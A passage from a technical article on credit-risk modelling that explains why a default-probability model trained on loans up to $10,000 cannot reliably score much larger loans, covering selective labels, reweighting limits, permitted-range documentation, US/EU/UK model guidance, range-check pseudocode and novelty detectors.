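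The car estimate is hardly more useful than the payday one for a loan far outside the range that produced it. Suppose the example lender starts from its PD of 8.3% at $10,000 and raises it by 16% for each additional $1,000, up to $40,000. If each increase is 16% of the original 8.3%, the PD at $40,000 is 48%. If the increases compound, the PD is multiplied by about 86, which puts it above the maximum possible value of 100%.

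The causal effect of loan size on default can also differ between customers of the same lender. *Dynamic Incentives in Credit Markets* (2018) studied a digital lender in Africa whose loan-size rules had sudden jumps, much like the payday thresholds. New customers who received a larger first loan were more likely to default on it. Repeat customers who received a larger increase over their previous loan were less likely to default. The lender relied on the promise of future loans to encourage repayment, and repeat customers had already seen it keep that promise.

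Experiments avoid some of the doubts about natural comparisons. Bryan, Karlan and Osman (2023), in *Big Loans to Small Businesses*, tested relatively large loans to businesses in Egypt. The average effects were small, but results varied widely between borrowers. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Larger Loans on Micro-Enterprise Profits in Egypt*, profits rose by 55% among the most successful borrowers and fell by 52% among the least successful, who were also less likely to stay in business. A business whose profits have halved has less money for repayments, though it may not default. Bryan and colleagues could use psychometric data, such as measures of attitudes to risk, to predict who would gain and who would lose, but an ordinary loan application doesn't include such data.

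*Observing Unobservables*, a field experiment with a South African lender, shows how to measure selection and the causal effect together. The researchers mailed 58,000 loan offers with randomly chosen interest rates. After people accepted, the lender revealed the actual rate, which the researchers had also randomised. The causal effect is the difference in default among people who accepted the same offer but paid different rates, and selection is the difference among people who paid the same rate after accepting different offers. The experiment varied interest rates, but a lender could do the same with loan amounts.

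None of these studies concerns an unsecured consumer loan of $40,000, and their findings differ on whether a larger loan raises or lowers a borrower's risk, so the example lender can't take an estimate from them. They do show that the lender should not treat the relationship between loan size and risk in its own records as the effect of lending people more.

### How past approvals can make large loans look safe

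The table of steady and stretched customers is for a lender that approved everyone. Suppose instead that the lender approved every application for $5,000, but interviewed everyone who asked for $10,000 and refused the stretched customers. The records would show a default rate of 7% at $5,000 and 3% at $10,000. A model without the interview notes would associate larger loans with lower risk.

If the lender then replaced the interviews with the model, it would approve all 1,000 applicants for $10,000, and 9% of them would default. Testing the model on held-out loans would not reveal the error beforehand, because the same underwriters chose those loans. This is called the selective labels problem. The example lender has approved nobody for more than $10,000, so it has no outcomes for loans above that amount.

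It is hard to prove that selection caused a pattern in loan records. Di Maggio and colleagues found that among personal loans funded through Upstart, the default rate did not vary with the borrower's credit score below 700. For credit cards and mortgages, which Upstart did not offer, default fell steadily as the score rose. Upstart's model could have produced the flat line by approving people with low scores only when their other information was good, but the researchers report that their results also hold for rejected applicants. They suggest that credit scores may be uninformative for some people, such as recent graduates and immigrants with short credit histories. They could test for selection because they also had data on what later happened to rejected applicants, whereas most lenders see only their own loans.

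### What a lender can still prove

*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) calculates how much a lender can prove about a model's errors when the lender knows only some of the outcomes. Each error is the squared difference between the predicted PD and the outcome, counting a default as 1 and repayment as 0. The method then averages the worst errors, for example the worst 5%. These are prediction errors, so the average does not measure how much money the lender loses.

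The method assumes that the odds of default for approved and refused applicants with the same recorded features differ by a factor of at most Γ (gamma). Suppose that 8.3% of the example lender's approved borrowers with certain features default on $10,000 loans. With Γ = 2, the PD of refused applicants with the same features lies between 4.3% and 15.3%, which is below the break-even PD of 16.7%. With Γ = 3, it lies between 2.9% and 21.4%, so the lender can no longer be sure that lending to them would be profitable. The lender cannot determine Γ from the data, so it has to choose a value and defend the choice.

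The method also requires overlap, because Γ multiplies the odds among approved borrowers. At $40,000 there are no approved borrowers and so no odds to multiply, which means that even a very cautious choice of Γ gives no range there.

More data of the same kind helps only up to a point. In Mansouri's simulations, the range of possible values for the average of a model's worst errors was 0.614 wide with 1,000 cases and 0.147 wide with 100,000. It would still be 0.095 wide with unlimited data, because more cases would not reveal the hidden outcomes.

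Mansouri also applied the method to LendingClub applications from 2012. Of 390,644 applications, 53,367 became loans with a known outcome. The company required a credit score of at least 660, so the 180,903 applicants with lower scores received no loans. This gap in credit scores resembles the example lender's gap in loan amounts. The study compared three models on the average of their worst 5% of errors, where lower is better.

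| Model | Issued loans only | All applicants, Γ = 1 | All applicants, Γ = 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression, defaults count double | 0.661 | 0.813 | 0.782–0.833 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.795 | 0.733 | 0.703–0.759 |
| Logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.770–0.831 |

The model that looked best on issued loans was the worst when all applicants were included. If the estimates for all applicants are right, a lender that chose its model by testing on its own loans would have picked the wrong one.

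Mansouri estimated outcomes for people with scores below 660 by extending a model of the issued loans, none of which were in that range, and states that the method's guarantee does not cover this use. The model used gradient-boosted trees, whose predictions stay flat beyond their data, so its predictions for a score of 550 were much like those for 660. One of the three competitors had the same design as this model, which may have helped that competitor.

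Mansouri also tested the method on issued loans alone, so that its answers could be checked against known outcomes. Each of 20 runs hid about 55% of these outcomes, with defaults more likely to be hidden. With no hidden difference assumed (Γ = 1), the method ranked the models in all 120 comparisons and got 16 wrong. With the correct limit of Γ = 3, it made no mistakes but left 83 comparisons undecided. A lender that allows for hidden differences will therefore often be unable to tell which model is better.

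Revealing the 16% of hidden outcomes selected by Mansouri's method removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty at a fixed error threshold, compared with 16% for a random selection. This works for outcomes that are recorded somewhere, such as in another organisation's files, but there is no record of whether an applicant would have repaid a $40,000 loan that no one made.

### Why reweighting cannot fill the gap

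Reweighting also needs overlap, and its formula shows what the lender misses without it. Let p(x) be the density of features among past loans, which measures how common each combination is, and let q(x) be their density among new applications. Let ℓ(x) be the model's average error for applicants with features x. The lender wants the average error over new applications, which it can rewrite as an average over past loans:

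∫ ℓ(x) q(x) dx = ∫ ℓ(x) [q(x) / p(x)] p(x) dx

The ratio q(x) / p(x) is the weight for each past loan. The calculation multiplies and divides by p(x), so it works only where p(x) is above zero. For loans above $10,000, p(x) is zero and q(x) is not. The correct equation then has an extra term:

average error = weighted sum over past loans + ∫ ℓ(x) q(x) dx over amounts above $10,000

Past loans contribute nothing to the extra term. The same is true if the lender replaces ℓ(x) with the default rate. Suppose that 30% of new applications are for more than $10,000, and that reweighting gives the correct default rate of 7% for the other 70%. The overall rate could be anything from 4.9%, if every large loan is repaid, to 34.9%, if none is. Software that rescales the weights to add up to 1 will output 7%.

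The software may not fail visibly, because it has to estimate the densities, and a smooth estimate is usually slightly above zero even where there are no data. The largest past loans then receive enormous weights. Suppose the lender has 10,000 loans, and 20 of them, all close to $10,000, get a weight of 500 while the rest get a weight of 1. A standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², gives about 80. Those 20 loans supply half of the total weight, but they provide no data on larger loans.

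Many analysts cap the weights to keep the results stable. Mansouri does something similar in the LendingClub study, which corrects for hidden outcomes by dividing by the estimated chance that an application became a loan. That chance was below 2% for about 75% of applicants, and Mansouri used 2% for all of them. This keeps their weights from becoming very large, but it can't supply the missing outcomes.

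### Assumptions that would justify an extrapolation

A lender can still put limits on the PD at $40,000 if it is willing to make an assumption that its records cannot confirm.

A lender could trust a formula, such as model 1 or model 2 from the amount sweep, but a good fit below $10,000 is weak evidence that either holds for larger loans. It would have a better argument if it knew why people default. For example, it might show that most defaults happen when a drop in income leaves too little for the monthly payment, and then calculate how often that would happen with a larger payment. It would need detailed data on household budgets, and it would have to assume that people with larger loans default for the same reason.

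A weaker assumption is that the PD never falls as the amount rises. The PD at $40,000 is then at least 8.3%, but it could still be 100%. This assumption can justify refusing a large loan if the PD at $10,000 is already above the break-even level, but it can never justify approving one. The payday results also suggest that the assumption is false for some borrowers.

The lender could instead assume a limit on how fast the PD rises with loan amount. In its two formulas, the PD rises by about 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points per $1,000 between $5,000 and $10,000. If it never rises faster than 0.5 points per $1,000, it is at most 23.3% at $40,000 and stays below break-even up to about $26,700. With a limit of 0.25 points, it is at most 15.8% at $40,000, and the lender could approve the loan. The decision depends on a limit that the lender has chosen, and household budgets give a reason to doubt that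 risk rises gradually. Someone with $1,000 a month to spare can manage the payment of $347 on a $10,000 loan or $693 on a $20,000 loan, but not $1,387 on a $40,000 loan.

If another lender has made loans of this size, its data would replace part of the assumption with real outcomes. The example lender would then have to assume that people with the same recorded features repay both lenders equally well. Differences in interest rates, debt collection and advertising could make this untrue, as could the other lender's own approvals, which create a new problem of selective labels. Two lenders in the same market can also have quite different customers. Di Maggio and colleagues found that people whom Upstart's model rejected but another lender funded tended to have worse financial outcomes than Upstart's own borrowers, for example by defaulting on their debts more often.

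### Why a correct PD would not be enough

Even with a correct PD, the lender would be uncertain how much it would lose when a borrower defaults on a large loan. The example lender's LGD is 60%, so it recovers $4,000 from a typical default on a $10,000 loan. Suppose that recoveries depend mainly on what the borrower can afford, and that the lender can collect at most $6,000. That is 15% of a $40,000 loan, so the LGD would be 85% and the break-even PD would fall from 16.7% to 12.4%. At model 2's PD of 13.6%, the expected profit of $880 would become an expected loss of about $480. But the LGD could also be lower for large loans, since going to court is more worthwhile for $40,000 than for $4,000. The lender can't tell from records of small defaults which effect is stronger.

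Large loans also concentrate losses. Suppose the lender has $4 million to lend, and the PD is 10% and the LGD 60% at every loan size. It can make 800 loans of $5,000 or 100 loans of $40,000.

| Illustrative portfolio of $4 million | 800 loans of $5,000 | 100 loans of $40,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected loss from defaults | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Standard deviation of that loss | $25,000 | $72,000 |
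| Defaults that turn profit into loss | 134 | 17 |
| Chance of an overall loss | below 1 in 1 million | about 2% |

With ten loans of $40,000, two defaults are enough to cause an overall loss, and the chance of at least two is 26%. These figures assume that borrowers default independently. If many of the large loans go to customers of the same building contractors, or to people in one industry, a single bad event could cause several defaults at once. The expected loss would stay the same, but a very large loss would become more likely.

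### Whether affordability and repayment history carry over

Small-loan records are arguably better evidence about large loans than this suggests. People often default because they lose their income, owe too much elsewhere or manage money badly, and these causes matter at any loan size. The ratio of the monthly payment to income adjusts for the burden of a larger loan. A person with a high income and ten years of reliable repayment might well be a good risk for a $40,000 loan, even if the lender has never lent that much.

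Some evidence supports a limited version of this view. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* trained models on 134,804 LendingClub loans from 2013 and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. The default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%, so the predicted PDs were inaccurate, but the models ranked borrowers about as well as before. Adding the same constant to everyone's log-odds removed most of the error in the PDs. If loan size works in a similar way, the example lender's model could still tell safer applicants for $40,000 from riskier ones. Its PDs would be wrong, though, and the lender could not correct them the same way, because the researchers calculated the constant from the 2016 outcomes and the lender has no outcomes at $40,000. The study tested changes in date and loan purpose, but not in loan amount.

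The evidence on repayment history is mixed. The African lender's repeat customers did better when their loans grew by more. But they may have repaid partly to qualify for a still larger loan, and that motive would weaken once they reached the maximum. In Egypt, according to Innovations for Poverty Action, the businesses that did worst with larger loans had done better with smaller ones. Loan officers did not foresee this, and believed larger loans would raise default risk more for the borrowers who turned out to be the most successful.

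The example lender can test part of the argument on its existing loans. If the payment ratio captures the burden of a loan, borrowers who earn $1,250 a month and borrow $2,500 should default about as often as borrowers with similar histories who earn $5,000 and borrow $10,000. If the default rates differ, the same ratio does not indicate the same risk at different loan sizes, even within the training range. The lender could also look for thresholds in its past rules where nearly identical applicants received different maximum amounts, and compare their defaults as Dobbie and Skiba did.

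Credit bureau files could extend the test to loans above $10,000. Some of the lender's past customers have probably since borrowed $20,000 or $40,000 elsewhere, and their repayments would show whether the scores from their small loans predicted how they handled large ones. Other lenders chose which of those customers to approve, so the approved customers would probably repay better than the full range of people who might apply. Trial loans to unscreened applicants would avoid that bias, but some of those borrowers would default.

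## Setting and documenting the loan amounts the model may score

Until the example lender has outcomes for larger loans, it needs a rule about which amounts its model may score. It could set the limit at the largest amount for which it has enough loans to check the model's PDs against actual defaults. This is a better limit than the training maximum of $10,000, because a maximum can depend on a single loan. If the lender had once made an exception and lent someone $25,000, its training maximum would be $25,000, but it would still have almost no evidence about loans of that size.

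### Counting loans and defaults by amount

The lender divides its past loans into bands by amount and counts the loans and defaults in each. This invented example has 10,000 loans. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for the default rate, calculated by Wilson's method, which is more accurate than the usual formula when defaults are few.

| Loan amount (illustrative) | Loans | Defaults | Default rate | 95% confidence interval |
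|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $1,000–$3,000 | 1,800 | 82 | 4.6% | 3.7–5.6% |
| $3,001–$5,000 | 3,100 | 184 | 5.9% | 5.2–6.8% |
| $5,001–$7,000 | 3,300 | 228 | 6.9% | 6.1–7.8% |
| $7,001–$8,000 | 1,200 | 89 | 7.4% | 6.1–9.0% |
| $8,001–$9,000 | 400 | 31 | 7.8% | 5.5–10.8% |
| $9,001–$9,500 | 180 | 14 | 7.8% | 4.7–12.6% |
| $9,501–$10,000 | 20 | 2 | 10.0% | 2.8–30.1% |

Only 20 loans were for more than $9,500. The interval for that band contains the break-even PD of 16.7%, so these loans alone can't show whether lending at that size makes money.

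To choose a limit, the lender has to decide how large an error it can tolerate. At a PD of 8%, a $9,000 loan has an expected profit of $562. If the true PD is 3 percentage points higher, the expected profit falls by $194, or about a third. Suppose the lender can live with that. The number of loans it needs in a band is then roughly:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / h²

Here p is the expected default rate and h is the tolerated error. With p = 0.08 and h = 0.03, n is 314 loans. A tolerance of 2 points would require about 700 loans, and a tolerance of 1 point about 2,800. The $8,001–$9,000 band passes with 400 loans. The 200 loans above $9,000 are too few even when combined, so the lender sets its permitted maximum at $9,000. The permitted minimum is $1,000 because the lender has no smaller loans.

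The result depends on the width of the bands. A single band from $8,001 to $10,000 would contain 600 loans and have an interval of 5.9–10.3%, which would seem to justify a limit of $10,000 even though 580 of those loans were for $9,500 or less. The lender should fix the widths before it looks at the counts, and keep the bands narrow near the top of the range.

This rule is arguably too strict. A logistic regression is fitted to all 10,000 loans, so its PD at $9,800 doesn't depend only on the 20 loans nearby, and the two formulas in the amount sweep barely differed below $10,000. A lender that trusted its formula could reasonably keep the limit at $10,000. But the band counts are useful because they don't assume any formula, and the stricter limit would affect few loans here, since only 2% of past loans were above $9,000.

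A narrow interval can also be evidence against the model. An average model PD of 4% for the $8,001–$9,000 loans would fall below the whole interval, and the lender would have to correct the model or lower the limit. Even a good match supports only the model's average PD for the band. The lender most needs accurate PDs near its approval cut-off, but 31 defaults are too few to check those separately.

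Only loans old enough to show their final outcome should count. If the lender had raised its maximum from $8,000 to $10,000 eighteen months ago, none of the larger loans would have reached the end of its 36-month term, and their default rate would look low partly because the borrowers had less time to default. Checking where the loans came from also helps. If most of the 400 loans in the $8,001–$9,000 band came through one building contractor, they would be weak evidence about other borrowers.

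### Checking the amount together with other features

An amount can be common among past loans but rare for a particular kind of borrower. The next table divides the same 10,000 loans by amount and monthly income.

| Number of past loans (illustrative) | Income under $2,000 | $2,000–$3,999 | $4,000–$7,999 | $8,000 or more |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $1,000–$3,000 | 620 | 760 | 340 | 80 |
| $3,001–$7,000 | 540 | 3,010 | 2,430 | 420 |
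| $7,001–$9,000 | 6 | 390 | 930 | 274 |
| $9,001–$10,000 | 2 | 20 | 116 | 62 |

Someone who earns $1,500 a month and asks for $8,500 is requesting an amount within the permitted range. The lender has made more than a thousand loans to people with similar incomes, but only six of those loans were for $7,001–$9,000. The model's PD for this person is therefore based almost entirely on data from people who borrowed less or earned more.

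The lender can't require 314 loans in every cell, because most cells would fall short. It could use a lower threshold, say 50 loans, to establish that it makes such loans regularly. At a default rate of 8%, 50 loans would produce about four defaults, which is enough to notice a very high default rate but not to estimate a PD. With the 50-loan threshold, the permitted maximum for people who earn less than $2,000 a month is $7,000.

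Term, purpose and collateral need the same check:

- **Term.** The example lender has made only 36-month loans. A 60-month loan of $5,000 is therefore out of range, even though $5,000 is its average amount. The longer term lowers the monthly payment but gives the borrower two more years in which to lose a job.
- **Purpose.** If nearly all loans above $7,000 paid off credit cards, the lender has little evidence about people who want $8,000 to start a business.
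- **Collateral.** The lender's loans are unsecured. A loan secured on a car would probably have a different LGD as well as a different PD.

Tables like this become impractical with many features. Five features with four bands each make 1,024 cells, so 10,000 loans would average fewer than ten per cell. The lender can tabulate the amount against one or two features at a time, but an application could pass all these checks and still be unlike any past loan.

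### Which amount the records contain

A loan file may contain the amount the applicant requested, the amount the lender granted and the balance still outstanding. Suppose that 300 of the example lender's borrowers asked for $15,000 and received $10,000 or less. If the modeller uses the requested amount, the training maximum appears to be $15,000, and the band table gains 300 loans above $10,000 with an acceptable default rate, even though nobody had to repay a loan that large.

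The opposite mismatch occurs when the modeller trains on granted amounts but the software scores requested ones. The simplest remedy is to keep training on granted amounts and, if the lender offers less than the applicant requested, to score the application again at the lower amount. The gap between the two amounts may also indicate risk, because an underwriter who cuts a loan may have seen something that is missing from the other features.

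Monthly records of outstanding balances can inflate a count by band because the same loan appears again each month. *A Novel Credit Model Risk Measure* (Yoshida, de Genaro and colleagues, 2023), a working paper from the Central Bank of Brazil, used records of this kind, which suited its purpose. In a count by band, however, the example lender's 20 loans above $9,500 could become 720 monthly rows and easily pass the 314-loan test. The lender should count each loan once, at the amount it originally paid out.

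### Borrowing other lenders' records

A lender with few large loans might add other lenders' records to the loan-amount bands where it has little data. Yoshida and colleagues tested whether this kind of pooling helps. They studied misuse, which they define as using a model built on a broad set of loans to make predictions for one part of that set. They did not study loans larger than any in the training data.

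Their measure starts from the difference between the average predicted PD of loans that defaulted and the average for loans that did not. They divide this by the standard deviation of the predictions, and then place the result on a scale between a perfect model and a random one. The algebra reduces to:

Credit scoring model risk = 1 − |ρ|

Here ρ is the correlation between the predictions and the outcomes, with a default counted as 1 and anything else as 0. The measure is 0 for a model that predicts every outcome correctly and 1 for a model that is no better than random guessing.

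The researchers applied it to loans to very small and small firms in São Paulo from 2014 to 2018. They fitted one model to loans from all banks, and separate models for each of the five largest banks and for the rest as a group. The separate models had lower model risk in every comparison except two, both for the same bank in 2017. The differences were often 0.03 or less, though in one case the measure was 0.47 for the shared model and 0.41 for the bank's own model.

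The banks had quite different customers and products. In March 2017, the share of loans that would default within a year ranged from 2.35% at one bank to 7.81% at another. The shared model used a separate average default rate for each bank, but the same effect for every other feature at all banks.

This is a reason to be wary of pooled records, though the test gave the separate models an advantage. The researchers tested each model on the loans they had used to fit it, and a model fitted to one bank's loans will match those loans well. A lender that pools records should still report how many of its own loans are in each band.

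The measure is less useful for choosing a permitted range than for comparing models on the same loans, and it does not make sense as a pass mark. It requires outcomes, so the example lender could not calculate it at $40,000. It also ignores the level of the PDs, so halving every PD would not change the correlation. And a low value may be impossible to achieve. If half of a group had a true PD of 4% and the other half 12%, a model that gave everyone exactly the right PD would still score about 0.85.

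### What to write down

The permitted range is useful only if the people who run, sell and review the loans can find it. For the example lender, the record might look like this.

| Item | Entry (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Estimating the PD of unsecured 36-month personal loans to people who apply on the lender's website |
| Uses not covered | Business loans, secured loans, other terms, applications through partners |
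| Permitted range | $1,000–$9,000 granted; maximum of $7,000 if monthly income is below $2,000 |
| Evidence | Loans and defaults by band, with confidence intervals, loan dates and the definition of default |
| Known limits | 20 loans above $9,500 and none above $10,000; unknown outcomes for refused applicants; LGD measured only on small loans |
| Exceptions | Head of credit risk, in writing, for one application at a time |
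| Review triggers | New product, sales channel or maximum amount; retrained model; a band's default rate moving outside its interval; more than 20 exceptions in a quarter |

Listing the uses not covered, including loans above a written maximum, prevents arguments later. Without that maximum, a sales manager could claim that a $40,000 loan is within the intended use because it is still a personal loan.

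The person who approves exceptions should not earn a bonus for loan volume. The Federal Reserve recommends clear responsibilities for managing models, with attention to conflicts of interest, and suggests using documentation to track exceptions. An exception lets the lender make the loan but doesn't make the model's PD more reliable, so the approver should record what other evidence supported the decision. A steady flow of exceptions usually means that the lender has started a new product without acknowledging it.

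The loan limit set in the software needs to match the documented limit. If the documented limit is $9,000 and someone later changes the software's setting to $15,000, the model will score loans above $9,000 anyway. Recording the model version and the date of each change makes such a mismatch easier to find.

### The US guidance

On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's letter SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, from 2011. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

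SR 26-2 treats any use beyond a model's intended purpose as a source of extra uncertainty. A bank should analyse the new use and review whether its existing controls can manage the added risk. The example lender would check whether approval limits and reserves designed for $5,000 loans still suit $40,000 loans.

Banks generally validate a model before they first use it, but the agencies accept that earlier use may be necessary, for example because of an urgent business need. In that case, they recommend that banks pay more attention to the model's limitations, explain those limitations to the people concerned and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. This guidance matters for larger loans because banks cannot compare the loans' PDs with final outcomes until the loans have run for years.

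Monitoring should take account of changes in products, exposures, activities, clients and the market. If the model no longer performs as expected, the bank may need to rebuild it, adjust it or apply an overlay (a correction to its output). The guidance also links the amount of oversight to a model's importance, which depends partly on the size of the portfolio it affects. Adding 1,000 loans of $40,000 to a portfolio of 9,000 loans of $5,000 would nearly double its value, from $45 million to $85 million. The model would then deserve much more scrutiny, even if its code hadn't changed.

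Although the guidance is not enforceable, regulators may act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that the guidance generally does not apply to banks with assets of $30 billion or less unless they have significant exposure to model risk. It also does not cover lenders that are not banks. But if a bank buys a model from one of these lenders, the agencies recommend that the bank understand the data behind it, which would include the largest loan amount in the training data.

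SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which can act by itself. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A range check that compares the loan amount with $9,000 is probably such a rule, even though the guidance covers the credit model it protects. The agencies let banks choose suitable controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover.

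In November the OCC addressed part of this gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI, including for credit decisions. The OCC uses the term "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence and their expected progress, not for machines that surpass human intelligence. Ordinary statistical credit models remain under the April guidance, so the framework matters most for generative and agentic systems.

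The first component of the OCC's framework is defined purpose and permitted use. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what a system should and should not do, who can use it, what data and actions it can access, and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank may do this before deployment and again after a material change. A maximum loan amount would fit in such a document for an AI agent that approves loans.

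The OCC suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, the authority it has and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. It gives the example that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. By the same reasoning, a plain scorecard that automatically approves $40,000 loans needs more control than a complex model that only advises on $4,000 loans. The framework covers only banks that the OCC supervises and creates no new requirements for them.

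### The EU and UK rules

Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation, explains that the EU's AI Act classes AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The requirements for these systems will not apply until 2 December 2027, a date set by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) after delays in preparing the technical standards that developers need.

A system in use before that date will come under the requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear whether raising a loan limit would count. Retraining the model on larger loans looks more like a design change than editing one number in the software, but the edit could expose borrowers and the lender to more risk. The high-risk category covers assessments of natural persons, whether or not the lender is a bank, so a model that assesses only companies falls outside it.

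The *Guidelines on Loan Origination and Monitoring* (2020) from the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that writes common rules for bank supervision, deal more directly with loan size. Lenders had complained that the draft was too demanding for small consumer loans. In replies published with the guidelines, the EBA accepted scorecards and other automated models for small loans, provided that the bank meets certain governance requirements. *Publication alert*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, adds that the bank should specify how it uses automated models in a way that suits the size, nature and complexity of the loan. Setting a permitted range of loan amounts is a straightforward way to do this.

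The guidelines also call for banks to document a model's method, assumptions and input data, and how they use its output in decisions, according to Open Risk Manual's online reference page *Creditworthiness Assessment Model*. These rules are in the part of the guidelines on governance, which is addressed to banks. A separate part, on assessing borrowers, also applies to other lenders covered by the EU's consumer credit and mortgage directives. A non-bank consumer lender therefore has to follow the rules on assessing borrowers but apparently not those on models. The guidelines don't cover non-bank leasing companies or unsecured consumer loans below €200.

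EU capital rules separately require banks that have permission to calculate capital using their own PD estimates to build their models on data that represent their actual borrowers and exposures. A bank that moved from $10,000 loans to $40,000 loans would find it hard to show this. The requirement does not apply to banks that use the regulator's standard risk weights or to lenders that are not banks. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA launches consultation on simplifying the credit risk framework* (2026) reports that the EBA began consulting on a simpler framework in February 2026. One idea, according to the consultancy iason, is to extend revised tests of representativeness to PD models. The EBA first developed those tests for estimates of how much of an unused credit line borrowers will draw.

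In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's model risk principles took effect in May 2024. They cover how banks develop, validate and use models, and specifically address both restrictions on a model's use and exceptions. They apply to UK banks, building societies and the largest investment firms if the regulator allows them to calculate capital with internal models. They do not cover smaller banks without that permission, credit unions, UK branches of foreign banks or non-bank lenders.

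## Detecting out-of-range applications and monitoring them

A written permitted range protects the lender only if the lender's software compares every application with that range before the model runs. This range check takes a few lines of code. Some applications pass it but still resemble no past loan, so the lender may want a statistical detector to flag them as well. The lender also has to monitor applications and repayments over time.

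### The range check

For the example lender's permitted range, the check might look like this in pseudocode:

```
check_and_score(application, amount):

    limit = 7000
    if monthly_income >= 2000:
        limit = 9000

    exposure = amount
             + balances on the applicant's loans from this lender
             + loans approved but not yet paid out
             + amounts in the applicant's other open applications

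    reasons = empty list
    if not (1000 <= amount <= limit):   add "amount"
    if not (exposure <= limit):         add "total exposure"
    if term is not 36 months
       or the loan is secured
       or the channel is not the website:

add "use not covered"

    log the original application, the reasons,
        the model version and the version of the range

    if reasons is empty:  return model_PD(application, amount)
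    else:                 return fallback(application, reasons)
```

The fallback is the procedure that decides an application when the lender is not allowed to use the model's score. If the lender then offers a smaller loan, it runs the check again on the new amount.

Without the test of total exposure, someone who could not get $40,000 in one loan could apply for $8,000 five times, and every application would pass. Total exposure includes open applications because a person can submit all five within a minute, before any has a balance. The test works only if the lender recognises the applicant each time, even with a different email address or spelling of their name. The single-loan limit also suits total exposure if past borrowers held one loan at a time. If many held two, the lender could count its records by total exposure and set a separate limit.

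The way the conditions are written also affects how missing values are handled. In most programming languages, any comparison with a missing number is false, so a rule such as "refuse if the amount is above 9000" lets an application with a missing amount through. The version above sends that application to the fallback and gives an applicant with no recorded income the lower limit.

Some software instead clips the amount, so a $40,000 request reaches the model as $10,000. Even model 1, which would otherwise predict a PD of 50%, then gives an ordinary 8.3%, and the loan officer has no sign that the request was out of range.

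Clipping can also make the records inaccurate. If the log stores the clipped amount, the monthly report shows a few extra requests for exactly $10,000. If the lender makes the loan and the borrower defaults, the lender may train the next version of the model on that default as if the loan had been for $10,000.

### Distance and density

Suppose someone who earns $9,000 a month, started the job two months ago and has no credit history asks for $8,500. Each of these facts may be common in the lender's records even if no past borrower had all of them. A detector gives every application a novelty score, and the lender sends applications that score above a threshold to the fallback. Researchers usually compare detectors by AUC, which here is the chance that a random out-of-range application gets a higher novelty score than a random ordinary one, so a detector that guesses has an AUC of 50%.

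The simplest detector measures how far an application is from the nearest past loans. The modeller rescales each feature to a standard deviation of 1, finds the closest loans, perhaps ten of them, and averages their distances from the application. This assumes that a gap of one standard deviation matters equally in every feature, which is rarely true.

The choice of features and scales can determine whether a distance check detects an unusually large loan. With 50 unrelated features, two past borrowers are typically about √(2 × 50) = 10 units apart. The example lender's loan amounts have a standard deviation of about $2,000, so an applicant for $40,000 is 15 standard deviations above $10,000. This applicant is about 18 units from a typical borrower with a $10,000 loan, which is easy to notice. If the modeller uses the logarithm of the amount, as in model 2, the gap is only about 3 standard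 deviations and the distance is 10.3. A distance based on five or six features that matter for repayment would probably work better than one based on all 50.

Density estimation models how common each combination of features is and flags the rare ones. The local outlier factor, for example, compares how closely past cases surround the new one with how closely they surround its neighbours. Density is hard to estimate when there are many features, and a rare applicant isn't necessarily risky.

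Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, tested detectors on records of intensive-care patients. In one test they multiplied a single measurement by 10, 100 or 1,000. The smallest of these is closest to the lender's case, where the request is eight times the mean loan. These are the AUCs on the larger database, which has 54,826 patients:

| Detector | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
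|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Local outlier factor | 84.4% | 89.4% | 90.5% |
| Distance inside a ResNet network | 74.4% | 88.9% | 91.3% |
| Low confidence, transformer | 50.9% | 55.8% | 71.3% |
| Low confidence, ResNet | 49.4% | 35.1% | 16.8% |
| Low confidence, simple neural network | 40.5% | 27.1% | 14.2% |

The methods in the last three rows treat an uncertain prediction as a sign of novelty. For two of the networks, this was worse than guessing because they became more confident as the measurement became more extreme. One of the density methods, HI-VAE, also did poorly, staying at about 50% however large the multiplier was.

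The detectors were much weaker on subtle differences. When the reference data contained only patients over 70, the detectors' AUCs for identifying younger patients ranged from 44% to 57%. A lender therefore can't rely on a detector to pick up a gradual shift towards somewhat different borrowers.

Detectors can also flag harmless novelty. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, compared 17 detectors on 14 tables, testing whether they could flag rows from a category missing from the training data while accepting ordinary rows from new people, places or periods. Average AUC was 57% for the model's confidence, 74% for nearest-neighbour distance and 82% for the researchers' own method. When set to catch 95% of the rows from missing categories, even that method wrongly flagged half of the ordinary rows. An extreme loan amount is easier to spot than a missing category, but false alarms are still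 relevant because a detector might rate the first $5,000 applicants from a new town as more unusual than a familiar kind of customer who requests a loan above the training range.

Testing on randomly chosen past cases hides this problem. Detectors' AUCs were 5 to 16 points lower on six of the tables when the ordinary cases came from new groups. Wu and colleagues address this by removing one group at a time from the reference data and scoring its members against the rest. The example lender could do this with regions and set its threshold so that ordinary borrowers from a removed region usually pass.

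### Comparing a whole month of applications

A lender can also test whether a batch of applications differs from its training data. It labels the training cases 0 and this month's applications 1, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the two groups are alike, the classifier's AUC should be close to 50%.

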